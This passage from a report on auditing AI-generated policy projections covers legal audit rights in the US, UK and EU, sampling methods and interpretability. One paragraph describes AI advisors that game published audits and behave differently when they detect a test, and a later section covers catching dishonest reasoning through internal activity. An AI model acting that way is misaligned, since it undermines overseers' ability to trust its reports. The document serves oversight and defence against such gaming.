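The shares also depend on the range the auditor chooses for each assumption. Replacing the 3% rate in the sea wall example with 7%, the higher of the two rates in US federal guidance, raises the discount rate's share from 46% to 87%. An assumption that no run varies has a share of zero, so if every run treats the flood as certain, the assumption that might matter most will have no share. The auditor should publish the ranges with the shares and also report how often the decision changes. In the sea wall example, the ministry should build in three of the four cases.

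### Rules an auditor could use today

US intelligence agencies have the clearest official rule about assumptions. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203, requires analysts to distinguish the intelligence they have from their own assumptions and judgements. They should state an assumption explicitly if it is central to an argument or fills a key gap in the information, and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. Each agency evaluates its own reports against the standards, and ODNI prepares findings from wider reviews for Congress.

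This rule would require an analyst to state the assumption that an adversary won't respond to 40 new units. The rule is less useful for assumptions that can't turn out to be wrong, such as a discount rate based on ethics, which an analyst might not think of as an assumption in this sense.

The analytic standards do not mention AI, but a companion directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to design and use AI so that staff can meet the standards where relevant. Staff remain accountable for the analysis, and recipients must be told when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it. Agencies must also audit their AI periodically. These rules therefore cover AI-generated projections, but each agency audits itself, and the directive guarantees only that agency's personnel the ability to review the results. Most of the directive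 does not apply to free public AI tools that no agency has modified. A report based on a figure from a free chatbot would still have to meet the analytic standards, but no one would have to audit the chatbot.

The Aqua Book is Britain's main guide to checking government analysis, and its current edition dates from July 2025 (Government Analysis Function, *The Aqua Book*, 2025). It sets out roles and checks for each stage of an analysis, from scoping to sign-off (Government Actuary's Department, *How we wrote the AQuA book*, 2025). The UK government's *The AQuA Book* includes AI among the methods that departments now use and has new guidance on "black box" systems, so it covers an AI advisor's projection for a ministry. However, it is guidance for the people who do the analysis and gives outsiders no right to inspect their work.

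The UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) tells departments to publish lists of their business-critical models, which helps outsiders a little. A member of parliament could find the ministry's flood model on such a list and ask about it. A script that an AI advisor wrote for a single memo would probably not be listed.

National audit offices and fiscal councils have stronger legal rights. Britain's National Audit Office has a framework for reviewing models, which Best Practice and Impact's *Resources* describes as a way to judge whether outputs are reasonable and robust. The National Audit Act 1983 entitles the office to documents it reasonably needs that a department holds or controls, and to explanations of them. This right should cover any prompts and logs the ministry kept, but not a model that an AI company runs on its own computers. The office also cannot question the merits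 of policy objectives, so a ministry might argue that auditors cannot review its choice of discount rate.

The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal council, has a similar right to government information under a 2011 act. The act requires it to explain the main assumptions in its own forecasts but doesn't let it consider the effects of alternative policies. So it could test an AI-generated costing with slower growth, but it couldn't compare the policy with an alternative. Neither act mentions AI, and both apply to a department's information however the department produced it.

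Bank regulators have the most detailed methods for checking models, but when US regulators revised their guidance in April 2026, they excluded generative AI and AI agents in a footnote. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "effective challenge", in which experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing criticise a model and get it changed. They examine its assumptions and design choices, and look for assumptions that several models share. These checks would suit an AI advisor well. The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model, so it probably wouldn't cover the sea wall formula even if a human had used it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms that banks face no supervisory criticism merely for ignoring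 the guidance.

In November, OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure, not on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. By the same principle, a one-line formula that determines the decision on a $1 billion project deserves a close look. But a projection often arrives as a draft memo, and an examiner who looked only at the type of task might class it as low-risk drafting.

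The OCC's framework sets no enforceable requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guide for examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the guide's questions, documents and risk tiers. Examiners can ask for a bank's own records, but the bank might not receive the code, data or methods behind a product it buys, according to the Federal Reserve's guidance.

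The EU AI Act allows the deepest access to AI systems, though for purposes other than auditing projections. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them through the provider's programming interface or to their source code. It can use this power only to check whether a provider complies with the act or to investigate systemic risks, so it can't use it to find out why a memo used a 4% discount rate. The act also requires logs and instructions for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Ordinary policy projections are not on the high-risk list. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

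None of these bodies clearly has both a mandate to question a projection's assumptions and a right to rerun the system behind it. A ministry could close much of this gap if its contract required the AI provider to supply full logs and let auditors run the same version of the model.

### Obstacles to an audit

Providers change and withdraw models, sometimes without renaming the product, so an auditor who repeats a request six months later may be testing a different system. The contract could require the provider to keep the old version available, and a ministry that uses a model with downloadable weights can store a copy itself. The most reliable precaution is to repeat the request several times when the advisor writes the memo and save the results with it.

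An oversight body with thousands of pages of logs will probably want an AI system to read them. If that system shares the advisor's defaults, it will tend to miss the same things. Suppose the advisor and the AI auditor each overlook an assumption in 20% of projections. If their errors are independent, both will miss it in 4% of projections, but if they always err on the same ones, both will miss it in 20%.

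Shared defaults can also make an audit look more complete than it is. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two independent counts, and auditors could treat hidden assumptions the same way:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂/m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of assumptions that two auditors found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. If one auditor finds 12, the other finds 10 and both find 8 of the same ones, the estimate is 15. Together they have found 14, so only about one seems to be missing. But the formula requires that an assumption found by one auditor be no easier for the other to find. Two AI auditors with similar training would probably find the same obvious assumptions and miss the same obscure ones, which would make m too large and the estimated total too small. An AI auditor and a coastal engineer would make a better pair. The oversight body can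 also plant assumptions in test projections and count how many each auditor finds.

AI companies can train their models for a published audit. An advisor might learn to state its discount rate because every audit checks it, but still not mention whose losses it counted. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of its case studies. An auditor can reduce the risk by changing the questions each time and basing them on real requests from officials. If the advisor states its discount rate in 90% of obvious tests but only 60% of ordinary memos, the auditor should use the lower figure.

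Cost is a smaller problem for large decisions. Sixty repeats on each of four systems make 240 runs, which would cost $1,200 at an assumed $5 each. The experts who read the results would cost more. But at a 4% discount rate, building the wall wastes $300 million, and even a 1% chance of preventing a mistake of that size is worth $3 million.

A ministry that commissions 1,000 small projections a year could audit 50 of them at random. If one projection in ten has a particular fault, the sample is over 99% likely to include at least one that has it. If only one in the 1,000 has the fault, the sample would miss it 95% of the time, so the few projections behind very large decisions should each have their own audit.

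### Reading a model's internal activity

When an advisor replies that the wall "is not worthwhile" and shows no calculation, an auditor might look for the discount rate inside the model. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between receiving a request and producing an answer. Anthropic has trained its Claude models to translate this activity into readable text, and reports finding content there that does not appear in the models' output.

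According to Anthropic, such techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. A translation may omit some of the assumptions behind an answer, but it could give an auditor leads to follow up. If a 4% rate appears in a translation, the auditor can vary the cost of the wall and see whether the advice changes at about $0.70 billion. If it does, two different kinds of evidence support that rate. If no rate appears in the translation, the tool may have missed it or the model may never have used one.

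The translation also comes from a language model, which might add 4% because that is a common rate. An auditor could test for this by putting unusual rates, such as 2.7%, in some requests and checking whether they appear in the translations. Omissions are harder to find this way. If the advisor treated the flood as certain because nothing in its processing concerned probability, the tool would have no activity about probability to translate.

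Access is a further obstacle. An outside auditor can run such tools on a model with downloadable weights, but needs the company's help to run them on a closed one. The British audit laws cover what the government holds, which normally doesn't include the internal activity of a model it rents.
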